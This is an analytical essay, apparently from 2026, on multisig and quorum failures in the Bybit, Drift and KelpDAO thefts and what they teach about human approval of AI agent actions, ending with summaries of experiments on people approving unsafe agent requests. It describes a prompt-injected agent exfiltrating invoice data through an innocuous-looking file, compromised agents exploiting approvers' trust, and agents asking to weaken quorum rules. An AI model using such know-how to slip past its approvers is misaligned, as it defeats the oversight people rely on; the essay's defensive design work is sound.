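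Google's phone check suggests a better arrangement, in which the system that will carry out the command sends the approvers its own description, including the database's name, its size and when a customer's record last changed. The company's developers can write the wording for each operation in advance, much as they would for clear signing, and the system can fill in the values. The agent should not be able to edit the wording or the software that displays it. The tests in *Approve What, Exactly?* suggest that the company may still need to hide the agent's own summary.

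Some commands are hard to describe this way. If an agent asks to run a script, approvers cannot tell from the command what the script will do, just as Bybit's signers could not see what the outside code would do to their wallet. The company can refuse such requests and offer the agent narrower operations, such as archiving one named database.

A readable and accurate display would probably have been enough at Bybit, because the signers had planned a transfer and knew what it should look like. People approving an agent's request often have no such plan to compare it with.

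## Drift, 2026: approvals obtained by deception and used later

Drift is a trading and lending platform on the Solana blockchain. In early 2026 it held about $309 million of users' assets, and a five-member Security Council controlled its settings through a 2-of-5 multisig. On 1 April attackers used genuine signatures from two members to make themselves the platform's administrator. They then took about $285 million, though Drift later put the loss at $295.7 million.

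Drift found no bug in its programs and no evidence that anyone had stolen the members' keys, according to The Hacker News (2026). The two members had apparently signed requests without understanding their effect, as Bybit's signers had. Drift's attackers already held the signatures they needed and could choose when to use them, whereas Bybit's attackers had to wait until the company started a transfer.

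### Signatures that did not expire

A Solana transaction normally refers to a recent block of the ledger, and the network rejects the transaction once that block is too old. OtterSec's *Solana Multisig Security* (2025) puts the limit at about 60 to 90 seconds. If someone signs a harmful transaction by mistake, an attacker has to use it almost at once.

A feature called a durable nonce removes the limit. The transaction refers to a value stored in a separate account on the blockchain, and the signature stays usable until that value changes. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) explains that signers who change their minds cannot withdraw the signature themselves, because whoever controls the account has to update the value.

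Durable nonces exist because some people need more than 90 seconds to sign a transaction. Anza's *Durable Transaction Nonces* gives the example of custodians, companies that hold assets for others and may sign on offline machines. SSP makes a wallet that needs approval on two devices, and its *Durable Nonces* points out that the normal limit can also expire while a user is still reading the transaction carefully, which discourages review.

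The day after the Bybit theft, more than 13 months before Drift lost its money, the security firm OtterSec warned that an attacker could collect durable-nonce signatures and use them at any later time. It advised teams to search the blockchain for nonce accounts under their signers' control. It also advised having signers act one at a time, with a two-minute wait after each, so that any unexpected transaction would show up or expire. The search would probably have found some of the accounts used against Drift, but not those the attackers controlled.

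### From the first signatures to the takeover

The attackers' preparations on the blockchain began on 11 March, when they funded a new token called CarbonVote. They traded it back and forth to create a price history near $1, although it had almost no real market.

On 23 March four durable nonce accounts appeared. Two belonged to the attackers and two were linked to council members, so BlockSec infers that two members had already signed something. Four days later Drift moved its council to a new multisig because the membership had changed. This planned move happened to void the signatures collected so far.

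A new nonce account linked to a member of the new council existed by 30 March, though Four Pillars dates it to the day before the theft. BlockSec and Four Pillars both conclude that the attackers again had two signatures out of five.

On 1 April Drift made a routine test withdrawal from its insurance fund. About a minute later, at roughly 16:05 UTC, the attackers submitted two transactions about two seconds apart. The first proposed handing over the administrator's powers and recorded one approval. The second added another approval and carried out the handover, without either council member having to do anything that day.

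The administrator could change the platform's safety settings, and the attackers changed several in a single transaction. They listed the CarbonVote token, took its price from a source they controlled, and let it count almost fully as collateral for loans. They also raised five withdrawal limits to about 500 trillion, too high to have any effect. Then they deposited the token and borrowed real assets against it, in 31 withdrawals over about 12 minutes.

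At about 18:10, Drift publicly told users to stop depositing. It paused the platform at 18:31, according to its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026).

### What is known about how the members came to sign

The blockchain records when the accounts appeared and what the transactions did, but not what the two members saw or believed. Drift blamed "transaction misrepresentation", from which Four Pillars infers that someone disguised the handover as routine business. BlockSec infers that the attacker may have used phishing or misleading signing requests.

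Drift also wrote, in a background account published during its investigation, that the attackers may have compromised two contributors' devices by sharing software with them. Drift called these findings preliminary and did not say whether the two contributors were the council members who signed. A separate trustworthy display could have exposed the request if malware falsified a member's screen, but it would have helped little if the member read the request correctly and believed a false reason for it.

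Nexus Mutual's *Drift Protocol* reports that the attackers obtained the signatures months before using them, but this does not fit the March dates. If the change of council voided all signatures collected earlier, those used on 1 April were at most five days old.

Drift at first suspected the North Korean group behind the Radiant Capital theft. In June, Drift (2026) announced that the security company Mandiant had completed a forensic investigation and conclusively attributed the attack to UNC6862, another North Korean group. Drift's summary of the investigation does not explain how the members came to sign.

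### Six months of ordinary business

Drift says the break-in likely came through a group claiming to be a trading firm, which approached its contributors at a large cryptocurrency conference in autumn 2025. The group's members knew the technology and had professional backgrounds that checked out. Over the next six months they met contributors in person at conferences in several countries and discussed trading strategies with them in a group chat.

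Between December and January, the group set up an investment product on Drift. It filled in the usual forms, attended working sessions and deposited more than $1 million of its own money. The contacts continued through March. The group shared links to its projects and tools, which did not stand out because this was normal in such a relationship. After the theft, Drift found that the group's chat messages were gone.

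Drift has not shown that anyone from the group asked a council member to sign anything. The relationship may only have given the attackers access to devices. But Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), a law firm's analysis, argues that this kind of trust makes later requests look routine, and that approval processes that rely on familiarity are vulnerable to this.

Familiarity can mislead even an approver who reasons well. Suppose a warning sign, such as unexplained urgency, accompanies half of all harmful requests and 5% of legitimate ones. An approver who thinks that one in ten requests from a stranger is harmful should raise that estimate to 53% on seeing the sign. After months of good dealings, the approver might think that only one request in 1,000 is harmful. The same sign then raises the estimate to just 1%, and the approver will probably approve the request.

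That reasoning is sound only if past requests are a fair sample of future ones. The trading group's past requests were not a fair sample, because the group behaved well for six months to be trusted later.

An AI agent that works beside its approvers every day gains the same trust without planning to or spending $1 million, and it keeps that trust if it is compromised. If the agent made 300 good requests before it read the planted instructions, approvers can infer very little from those requests about the next one.

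A company can reduce the problem by basing how closely it reviews a request on what the action could destroy, regardless of the agent's record. A 1% chance of harm is tolerable for renaming a file but far too high for deleting the only copy of the customers' records. Crowell & Moring similarly recommends that approvers of major actions have complete and independently verified information before they act, and that companies check outside contributors no matter how long they have worked together.

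The company could also send the riskiest requests to someone who does not work with the agent. That person would know less about the project and take longer, but would not be in the habit of approving the agent's requests. Drift plans to share its signers' identities only on a need-to-know basis, which makes the signers harder to befriend. This conflicts with L2BEAT's rule that councils should publish their members' names or pseudonyms so that outsiders can judge their independence. A company overseeing an agent can avoid the conflict by telling its auditors who the approvers are and hiding this from the agent.

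### Would fixing one fault have been enough?

Three faults made the theft easier: the threshold was low, the signatures did not expire, and the council's multisig had a timelock of zero.

Crowell & Moring recommends requiring a majority, such as three of five. Under that rule the attackers would have needed one more signature, and they might well have got it. They had collected two, lost them when the council changed, and apparently replaced them within days. They had also spent months getting to know several contributors, so the members' mistakes may not have been independent.

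The change of council cancelled every signature the attackers held, so it also gives an idea of what expiry alone would have achieved. It seems to have delayed the attackers by about three days. BlockSec suggests that the change may even have helped them, since signers expect unusual administrative requests during a reorganisation.

A ban on durable nonces would also have forced the attackers to submit each transaction within about 90 seconds of its signing. They could still have deceived the two members on different days, because the multisig keeps recorded approvals. But after the first deception, a proposal to replace the administrator would have been visible on the public blockchain while they tried to deceive the second member. Someone might have noticed it, although Four Pillars observes that no real-time alert interrupted the actual attack.

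Expiry and the threshold work much better together. Suppose attackers approach all five members once a week for five weeks. Each approach has a 0.1 chance of producing a signature, independently of the others, and nobody who refuses raises the alarm. If signatures never expire, the attackers can combine successes from different weeks, and each member has a 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41, chance of signing at least once. If approvals lapse every week, enough members have to make the mistake in the same week. The chance that the attackers succeed at some point is then:

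| Rule | Approvals never expire | Approvals lapse weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| 3-of-5 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Either change alone roughly halves the risk, while making both divides it by 16. A week is also long enough to read a request properly. For an AI agent's request, a company could allow a day, and cancel the approval sooner if the list of approvers or the facts behind the request change, for example if a backup fails.

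Of the three repairs, a timelock is the most likely to have saved the money on its own. Four Pillars proposes a delay of at least 48 hours for such changes. With that delay, the handover approved on 1 April could not have taken effect until the afternoon of 3 April, and until then the attackers would have had no power over the limits or the list of accepted tokens. The two members had been deceived, so once warned they would presumably have helped to cancel the handover.

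As at Bybit, the delay would have helped only if someone noticed the pending change, so Drift's recovery plan pairs timelocks with alerts. A timelock must also apply to changes to its own delay, or attackers with two signatures could first reduce the delay to zero and then make other changes immediately.

Four Pillars also faults the platform for letting an administrator remove several protections in one transaction. The program could have capped how much a newly listed token counts as collateral, or delayed any increase in that amount. Drift's limits failed because the attackers could change them, whereas Ronin's 2024 loss stayed small because the people withdrawing could not change its limit on each withdrawal.

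Drift has said that it will remove durable nonces from its own signing, and Solana may drop them altogether. A draft proposal published on 5 November 2026 would end them no earlier than 5 May 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Solana Draft Would End Durable Nonces No Earlier Than May 5, 2027* (2026). Its stated aim is to simplify the network's rules, which have led to bugs, rather than to respond to the theft. The draft also names other programs that could support delayed signing, so a council would still have to set its own expiry for approvals.

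### The case against delay

Some decisions cannot wait 48 hours. If a platform's developers discover a bug that lets thieves steal all its funds, a timelock on the repair leaves the platform exposed for two days. On a public blockchain, thieves may find the bug by reading the pending repair. A company whose agent detects an intruder in its servers will want to respond within minutes.

The usual answer is to have a fast path and a slow path. The fast path can only stop things, by pausing a system, refusing a request or cancelling a pending one. Everything else, including restarting, takes the slow path, with its full quorum and delay. One person can be enough to authorize a stop, because a mistaken stop usually interrupts service for some hours, whereas a mistaken approval can lose everything. Optimism's pause and Buterin's proposal to let any council member delay withdrawals both follow this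 pattern.

Whoever can carry out an action must not also control the safeguards that could stop it. At Drift, anyone who controlled the administrator's role could switch off the withdrawal limits, the closest thing the platform had to an automatic brake.

Stopping also has to be quick. Drift paused more than two hours after the takeover, long after most of the money had gone. Other companies stopped a little of it on its way to Ethereum. The bridge Wormhole delayed two transfers until late July, and 3.36 million USDC was frozen during transfers through a service run by Circle, the token's issuer. Together, these were worth about $8.6 million at Drift's prices for the day of the theft, or 3% of the loss. Four Pillars criticises Circle for not freezing anything in the first hours, even though security firms were publicly raising the alarm. It suggests that platforms pause automatically when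 they detect a change of administrator, an odd new market or a sudden jump in withdrawal limits, all of which happened at Drift within minutes.

Pauses can also harm users. A trader who cannot close a losing position may lose more, and an attacker or a faulty alarm could trigger pauses repeatedly. An automatic end date, like the one on Optimism's pause, limits this harm, provided that the full quorum can extend a pause during a real attack.

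Some requests sound like requests to stop something but are not. An agent might report an intrusion and ask to delete a database immediately, before the intruder can copy it. Revoking an administrator's access or switching off a backup can sound just as protective. The company can test such a request by asking whether it could fully undo the action the next day. It could disconnect the database from the network at once and leave the deletion to the slow path. That would cut off a real intruder, and if the agent is wrong or compromised, the company would lose some hours of service but keep its data.

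Some systems, such as a hospital's records system, cannot simply be switched off while a repair waits out a timelock. Arbitrum allows immediate changes with nine votes out of 12, which leaves the vote threshold as the only safeguard when members have the least time to check. L2BEAT's warning about manufactured emergencies is especially relevant here, because an agent may be the only source reporting the emergency. A company that needs fast changes can write a short list of them in advance, such as restoring the last tested version of a program, and require independent evidence of an emergency before anyone makes one.

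## KelpDAO, 2026: a single verifier fed false records

KelpDAO, or Kelp, ran a bridge that released tokens when a service called a verifier confirmed that a transfer had begun on another blockchain. The verifier was automated and, as at Ronin, no person read the requests. The theft shows that an approval gives little protection when it is based on false records.

Kelp issues rsETH, a token that represents ether its customers have deposited to earn rewards. On 18 April 2026 the bridge released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, for a transaction that never happened. It had accepted a message numbered 308 as coming from Unichain, a smaller blockchain, but Unichain had sent only 307 messages, according to BlockSec's *The Decentralization Dilemma* (2026).

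Kelp had built the bridge on a messaging system from LayerZero Labs, which also ran the only verifier on this route. The verifier checked events on Unichain by querying several servers. According to LayerZero Labs' *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), attackers falsified the answers from two of the company's own servers and made an outside provider unavailable. The verifier fell back on the two servers and signed based on their false answers. Its signature was valid, and its keys had not been compromised. Investigators attribute the theft to North Korea and, with medium confidence, to the group that attacked Bybit.

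The two servers gave false answers only to the verifier. LayerZero's monitoring tools queried the same servers and received correct answers, so they showed nothing wrong. LayerZero Labs is now developing a check that compares the answers the verifier receives with those other observers receive. A company overseeing an AI agent should likewise keep a copy of exactly what each approver saw, because an auditor who looks up the same record later may get a different answer.

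### Several approvers, one source

The single verifier was itself a quorum. LayerZero Labs describes a committee of servers that each produce a signature, and the verifier's program on the blockchain accepts an approval only if enough of them sign. But all the servers relied on the same false records, so a larger committee would have signed too.

Bybit's signers saw a false display, which a second display could have exposed. At Kelp, the underlying record was false, so even a perfect display would have shown false information.

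Suppose three approvers must all agree, and each refuses any request that the records contradict. Each source of records has a 0.1 chance of being false. If the approvers share one source, a harmful request passes with probability 0.1, and adding more approvers who use that source doesn't lower it. If one of the three uses a second, independent source, the probability falls to 0.01, and with three independent sources it falls to 0.001.

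Sources that look separate may not be independent. LayerZero's first account of the theft, *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026), described the two falsified servers as independent because they ran on separate clusters with no direct connection, but the attackers reached both with access stolen from one developer. A useful test is whether one person, login or program could alter both sources.

The same question applies to the database deletion. The agent says a backup exists. To check, one approver opens the backup service's status page, another reads last night's report and a third looks at a dashboard. If all three sources draw on a log that the agent can write to, the approvers have effectively made only one check. It would be better for one of them to restore a few customers' records from the backup on a machine the agent can't reach.

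Some later designs combine different kinds of sources. The security firm ChainSecurity audited one for Sky, a cryptocurrency project that sends its governance decisions between blockchains. Each message needs confirmation from at least two of three sources: a group of LayerZero-based verifiers, a competing messaging service, and a multisig that Sky controls. LayerZero Labs is writing a second version of its verifier software in another programming language and will require both versions to agree. That would help against a flaw in one version, the kind of problem that exposed all 150 of Chainflip's validators at once.

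### When sources go silent

Falling back on the remaining servers is sensible during an ordinary outage, because otherwise one provider's failure could stop every transfer. But it also meant that the attackers only had to stop the outside provider's records from arriving, which is usually much easier than falsifying them.

Suppose a verifier has five independent sources. An attacker has a 0.1 chance of falsifying each one and can silence any of them at will. If the verifier accepts whatever the remaining sources agree on, the attacker only needs to falsify one source and silence the rest, so the probability of a false approval is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41. If the verifier always requires matching answers from three of the five, even when some are silent, the probability is about 0.009.

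The required number of sources therefore has to stay fixed when some of them drop out. LayerZero Labs says its verifier now needs agreement among several sources with different providers, hosting and locations. Previously, the verifier may have accepted a single source without comparing it with others. According to COIN360, Kelp cited a review by the analysis firm Chainalysis which found that this was the default setting.

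Refusing lets an attacker halt the service by silencing three of the five sources. Like a mistaken pause, a halt usually does much less harm than a false approval. A system can keep small, reversible actions moving during an outage and hold only the large ones.

The verifier lost its outside source before it signed, and that loss was itself a warning. LayerZero Labs dates the start of the disruption to 16:30 UTC, more than an hour before the release at 17:35, though LayerZero's first statement put the start at 17:20. OpenZeppelin, a security firm, passes on advice to compare records from independent providers and treat any mismatch as a possible attack. A sudden loss of sources deserves the same suspicion, at least when a very large request arrives during it.

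Human quorums can shrink in the same way. When two of its five approvers are on holiday and one is ill, a company that normally requires three approvals might accept a majority of whoever answers. That leaves two people, or one if the other misses the message. An agent that chooses when to submit its requests would then, in effect, choose who reviews them. The company should name substitutes in advance or let the request wait.

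### Did Kelp lower the requirement?

LayerZero blamed Kelp in its first statement, published the day after the theft. LayerZero said that it had recommended using several verifiers, that Kelp had chosen only one anyway, and that LayerZero's own system had "functioned exactly as intended".

Kelp answered on 20 April that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default. Unchained reported that the two teams had shared a communications channel since January 2024 and that, according to Kelp, LayerZero had never used it to recommend a specific change. In a longer memo on 5 May, Kelp said that LayerZero staff had reviewed its configuration in eight discussions over two and a half years without warning of a serious risk. The memo included a screenshot that showed a LayerZero employee writing that there was "no problem on using defaults". CoinDesk could not authenticate the screenshot (*Kelp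 claims that LayerZero approved the setup it blamed for $292 million*, 2026).

Kelp's choice was common, even though LayerZero may well have recommended something better. The data company Dune examined about 2,665 application contracts active on LayerZero over 90 days and found that 47% required only one verifier, 45% required two and about 5% required three or more, according to a post quoted by ForkLog.

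On 8 May LayerZero changed its position, apologised for its communication and wrote that "we made a mistake" in letting its verifier act alone for high-value transactions (LayerZero, 2026). The company had not kept track of what the verifier was protecting.

Accounts conflict on how Kelp came to have only one verifier. OpenZeppelin describes a default that Kelp adopted once and never revisited. LayerZero Labs wrote in its full report, published on 18 May, that the bridge had required two verifiers and that its owner changed this to one. LayerZero had already told CoinDesk that Kelp "manually downgraded" the setting. The report gives neither a date nor a reason for the change, so the claim that Kelp lowered the requirement currently rests on the word of LayerZero, which has a stake in the answer. The date should be recoverable because the setting is stored on the blockchain.

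Kelp still says that LayerZero approved the configuration, according to the news site The Defiant. Both accounts could be true, since Kelp may have lowered the number of verifiers and LayerZero's staff may have seen the result without objecting. The full report is more even-handed than the first statement. It examines five layers of protection and finds that two failed: the number of verifiers, which was Kelp's responsibility, and the verifier's sources, which were LayerZero's.

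Sujith Somraaj, a security researcher, said he had reported the same attack pattern through LayerZero's bug bounty programme and that the company rejected it. LayerZero confirmed to CoinDesk that the programme excluded single-verifier set-ups, because otherwise anyone could create an unsafe application and claim a reward for breaking it. That is a fair reason not to pay, but it left a risk that LayerZero treated as its customers' responsibility, while Kelp took LayerZero's silence as reassurance.

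### Changing the rule is a high-stakes action

The number of verifiers lay outside the code Kelp's auditors had agreed to examine, so they had no reason to look at it. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) remarks that it was "just a setting". That setting determined how many independent parties an attacker had to defeat to empty the bridge.

The account that set the bridge's rule could also change it alone. LayerZero Labs' report identifies that account as an ordinary one controlled by a single key. The verifier's own rule was better protected, since changing its list of signers required a quorum of the existing signers.

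Strengthening an approval rule adds little protection if the procedure for changing the rule is weak. Suppose a bridge needs two independent verifiers, each with a 0.1 chance of approving a forged message, so the chance that both approve it is 0.01. If an attacker also has a 0.1 chance of stealing the one key that can replace the verifiers, the total risk is 1 − 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.11. Requiring five verifiers would reduce that only to about 0.10. Nobody stole such a key at Kelp, but LayerZero Labs now advises every application to require a multisig for changes to its verifiers.

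It also advises applications to record their chosen settings explicitly, even when they match the default. An application that follows the default depends on LayerZero Labs' multisig, which can change the default for everyone. In May, that multisig required three signatures out of five, and the company was raising the requirement to seven out of ten.

LayerZero's verifier now checks an application's rule before signing and does not sign if it would be the only verifier required. This protects against a lowered threshold even when the owner lowered it deliberately. It can also leave applications without service where no other verifier is available. CoinDesk found at least two connected blockchains where LayerZero's verifier was still the only one listed. Human approvers could apply a similar check if each request showed how many approvals it needs. They could then refuse to be the only reviewer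 of a destructive request.

A request to change a quorum rarely looks dangerous, because granting it deletes nothing itself, even though it makes later deletions easier. For example, an agent might report that approvals are holding up a long migration and ask for one approval instead of three until Friday. The company should judge the request by the worst action the new rule would allow. At a minimum, lowering the number should take as many approvals as the old rule required, plus a delay and a notice to every approver, and a temporary reduction should end automatically. The agent should not be able to submit such a request.

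Some rule changes take a single click, such as Claude Code's option to stop asking about similar commands. That option is reasonable for running tests, but no individual approver should have it for actions that need a quorum.

### People who stopped part of the loss

Kelp's team limited the damage. *rsETH LayerZero OFT Exploit* (2026), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, shows a multisig controlled by Kelp blocking the thief's wallet 48 minutes after the release. The verifier then approved a second forged message, for 40,000 rsETH worth about $95 million, but the block prevented the release.

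The thief deposited stolen rsETH as collateral on the lending platform Aave and had borrowed about 52,000 ether within roughly eight minutes of the release. According to Rekt's *KelpDao*, the borrowed money was gone before Aave's emergency multisig had gathered enough signatures to pause. This supports letting one person stop a system, though eight minutes is little time even for one person. Runtime Verification suggests automatic limits on the bridge or on how much collateral a lender accepts.

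Some of the borrowed ether was on Arbitrum, where the Security Council did freeze it. At 03:35 UTC on 21 April, 58 hours after the theft, the council moved 30,766 ether out of the thief's reach. This ether was worth about $71 million, almost a quarter of the value stolen. The action needed approval from nine of the council's 12 members. Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) says that contributors prepared the transaction and the council verified it before signing.

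The members had good evidence that did not come from whoever drafted the transaction. The theft was visible on public blockchains, and law enforcement supplied information about the thief's identity, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. Council member Griff Green also described "countless hours of debates" in DL News' *Arbitrum takes back $71m from Kelp DAO hacker*. This human quorum handled an unusual request carefully and got it right, but the case is weaker evidence about manipulation because nobody is known to have tried to deceive the members.

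They were also lucky to have enough time. Parameter reported that the thief left the ether in place for more than two days, then began moving the remaining funds within hours of the freeze.

Most critics accepted the result but worried about the council's power to bring it about. To move the ether without the thief's key, the council temporarily changed the software that connects Arbitrum to Ethereum. BlockSec points out that the same method could move anyone's assets, and that only the council's norms prevent this. People replying to the council's notice asked it to publish the conditions for such action and who may request it. Patrick McCorry of the Arbitrum Foundation replied to critics that the council's powers had always been public and that token holders elect its members.

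As a safeguard, the council could not decide alone what happened to the frozen ether, which could move again only through Arbitrum's governance. Token holders voted to send it to a fund for the theft's victims, and on 8 May a judge let the transfer proceed despite a competing claim, according to The Block's *LayerZero issues public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026). If the council had frozen the wrong person's ether, token holders could have voted to return it.

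Arbitrum's council used this emergency power again on 30 October, this time about a day after a theft from the exchange Binance. It froze 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens, according to Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated article with a human editor.

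## How often people approve unsafe agent requests: two experiments from 2026

People who supervise AI agents usually decide in seconds, many times a day, whereas Arbitrum's council members debated for hours before they froze the Kelp thief's ether. Two experiments from 2026 measured how often people approve agent requests they should refuse. In one, volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary prompt and 24% when they saw the best alternative. In the other, people who were asked about every action approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task.

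Both experiments tested one person deciding alone. The result for several approvers would depend on how often they make the same mistake.

### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unsafe request that looks harmless. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

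The user allows the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. An approver who checks all three will find nothing wrong. The request breaks the user's rule only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself.

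Bybit's signers approved something different from what their screens showed, but here the screen is accurate and easy to read. Action binding does not help, because the agent sends exactly the file the approver agreed to. The approver needs to know where the file's contents came from.

### Four prompts, each tested on 20 people

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four prompts. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, six harmless and six unsafe, involving email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing. The volunteers made 960 decisions in total.

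The simplest prompt gave a short description of the action. Another added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The chronological log also included the user's original instructions and everything the agent had done. The Cumulative Consent Ledger contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the effect of the pending action.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
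|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Volunteers approved unsafe requests 31 percentage points less often with the ledger than with the simplest prompt, but approved harmless requests only six points less often. They were therefore better at telling the two apart with the ledger, and a little more cautious.

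Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The evidence that the ledger's layout helped is weaker. After adjustment for factors such as task length, the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the layout may have made no difference.

The ledger also took twice as long to use as the short description, and volunteers found it more demanding. Suppose a company's agent makes 10,000 requests, of which ten are unsafe, and the rates in the experiment hold. Replacing the short description with the ledger would stop about three more unsafe requests, but it would also block about 580 more harmless ones and add roughly 47 hours of reading. The ledger is worth using for the few requests that could destroy a live database, but not for routine commands.

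However, these rates would probably not hold where unsafe requests are rare. Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, and someone who knows that many requests are unsafe has reason to stay suspicious. Approvers who rarely see an unsafe request would probably refuse fewer requests, both safe and unsafe.

Even with the ledger, volunteers approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests. The ledger gave no advantage when the violation depended on a chain of steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with it and the same number with the log. These numbers are small, but Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files. They suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account.

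### A record the agent does not write

The ledger follows four design principles:

- Restate the user's intent. The screen quotes the original restriction word for word, so the approver does not have to remember it.
- Bind the review to the exact action. This combines action binding with a display of the actual tool, file and recipient.
- Combine the action with its history. In the invoice example, a statement above the decision buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.
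- Keep every claim checkable. The statement links to the recorded events that support it, and the screen marks missing evidence as missing.

The ledger does not include a verdict on whether the request breaks the rule. In the experiment, a verdict would have given the ledger's users a fact that the log's users lacked.

This information comes from a separate recorder, not the agent's own account. The recorder captures each tool call the agent makes, with its details and effects. When the agent writes a file, the software records which sources went into it and carries that history to any later copy. It keeps a sensitive source in the history even if it cannot determine whether the agent copied anything from it. If the agent described report.csv as a summary, the approver would still see the same information.

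This makes the ledger a working example of independent evidence, as long as neither the agent nor an attacker can alter the recorder or the user's restriction.

The volunteers saw correct statements about each request. In real use, the software has to work out the consequences itself, so Hossain and colleagues tested that step separately. The software compares each pending action with the user's restriction and classifies it as allowed, a violation or unknown. It caught 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and classified six as unknown. It raised false alarms on five of 120 harmless actions and classified two others as unknown.

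The software detected 95% of the local violations and 86% of the cumulative ones. Without the links between files and their sources, it would have detected only 60% of the cumulative ones. Attacks designed to get around the software lowered the detection rate for cumulative violations from 86% to 75%, and gaps in the recording lowered it to 64%.

The software can also block actions without asking anyone. When it blocked every action it classified as a violation or unknown, the number of runs with an unsafe effect fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer harmless runs. Both agents used small models in scripted scenarios, so these results are limited evidence about more capable agents.

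Hossain and colleagues suggest blocking clear violations automatically and sending unknown cases to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing. This would suit a quorum, because its members would see fewer requests and could spend longer on each. But a wrong statement in a shared ledger would be a source of error common to all the members, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people notice such statements.

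### Why writing rules in advance gave less protection

Another way to reduce the number of decisions is to let people set rules before the agent starts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each received $10 to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel to an airport and trip planning.

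The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

One group decided whether to allow each action. In the second group, an AI model had already allowed eight necessary actions, and participants decided on the other ten, including all seven excessive ones. The third group wrote rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it.

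| Group | Participants | Excessive actions approved when asked | Excessive actions that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about every action | 34 | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| AI model decided some | 44 | 46.1% | 46.1% |
| Wrote rules in advance | 35 | 66.8% | 60.4% |

After adjustment, the people who wrote rules blocked excessive actions at a rate 20 percentage points lower than those who decided on every action, with a 95% interval of 8 to 32 points. The gap between the rule writers and the AI-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, but the results were similar without them.

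The rules gave little protection because most of them postponed the decision until the assistant made a request. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and "never" for only 16. When asked, they approved two thirds of the excessive requests. These approvals accounted for 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules.

The categories were broad, so "ask" was sometimes a reasonable choice. A ban on spending, for example, would have stopped the lounge pass but also the ride to the airport. Both actions involving private information were excessive, so a ban on them would have blocked nothing useful. Participants did not know this in advance, and 23 of 35 chose "ask". Those 23 then approved 32 of the 46 requests for private information.

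It is less clear why the rule writers approved more when asked. People who chose "never" did not receive those requests, so the people who did may have been more permissive. This cannot fully explain the result, because more excessive actions ran in the rule writers' group even after accounting for everything the "never" rules blocked. The smaller number of prompts does not explain it either, since rule writers saw 10.9 on average and the AI-assisted group saw ten. Writing rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment did not test this.

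The 40.3% figure also overstates how many mistakes people made. Yan counted any action outside the task as excessive, even if the participant was happy with it. Of the 34 people who decided on everything, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Without that request, their approval rate is 32%. But some approvals conflicted with what people had said they wanted. The rule writers approved or refused 56 requests for actions to which they had earlier answered "never", and they approved 24 of them.

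No real money or messages were at stake. The prompts did not recommend approval, so an agent that argued for its requests might have received more approvals.

An "ask" rule determines who decides but does not limit what they may approve. If an agent should never edit the list of approvers, the company needs a rule that blocks that action. For other actions, narrower rules may work better than broad ones. Yan suggests, for example, letting an assistant write to one familiar recipient while still asking about new ones.

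The software must also recognise which actions a rule covers. Yan tested an AI model that sorted tools into categories from their descriptions. With its labels, a "never" rule would have missed 14% of the tools it was meant to block. The experiment itself used fixed labels that Yan had checked.

### Approval rates in deployed agents

Both experiments were short, so they provide little evidence of how people respond after months of prompts. Product data cover longer use but are harder to interpret.

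Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and later that the figure was 97% by August. Most requests are safe, so these rates don't measure how carefully people read them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Of these, 720 would have required a person's approval under the older system, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of them. A careful person might also have approved nearly all of them.

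A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers who thought they were taking part in a coding study. In each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

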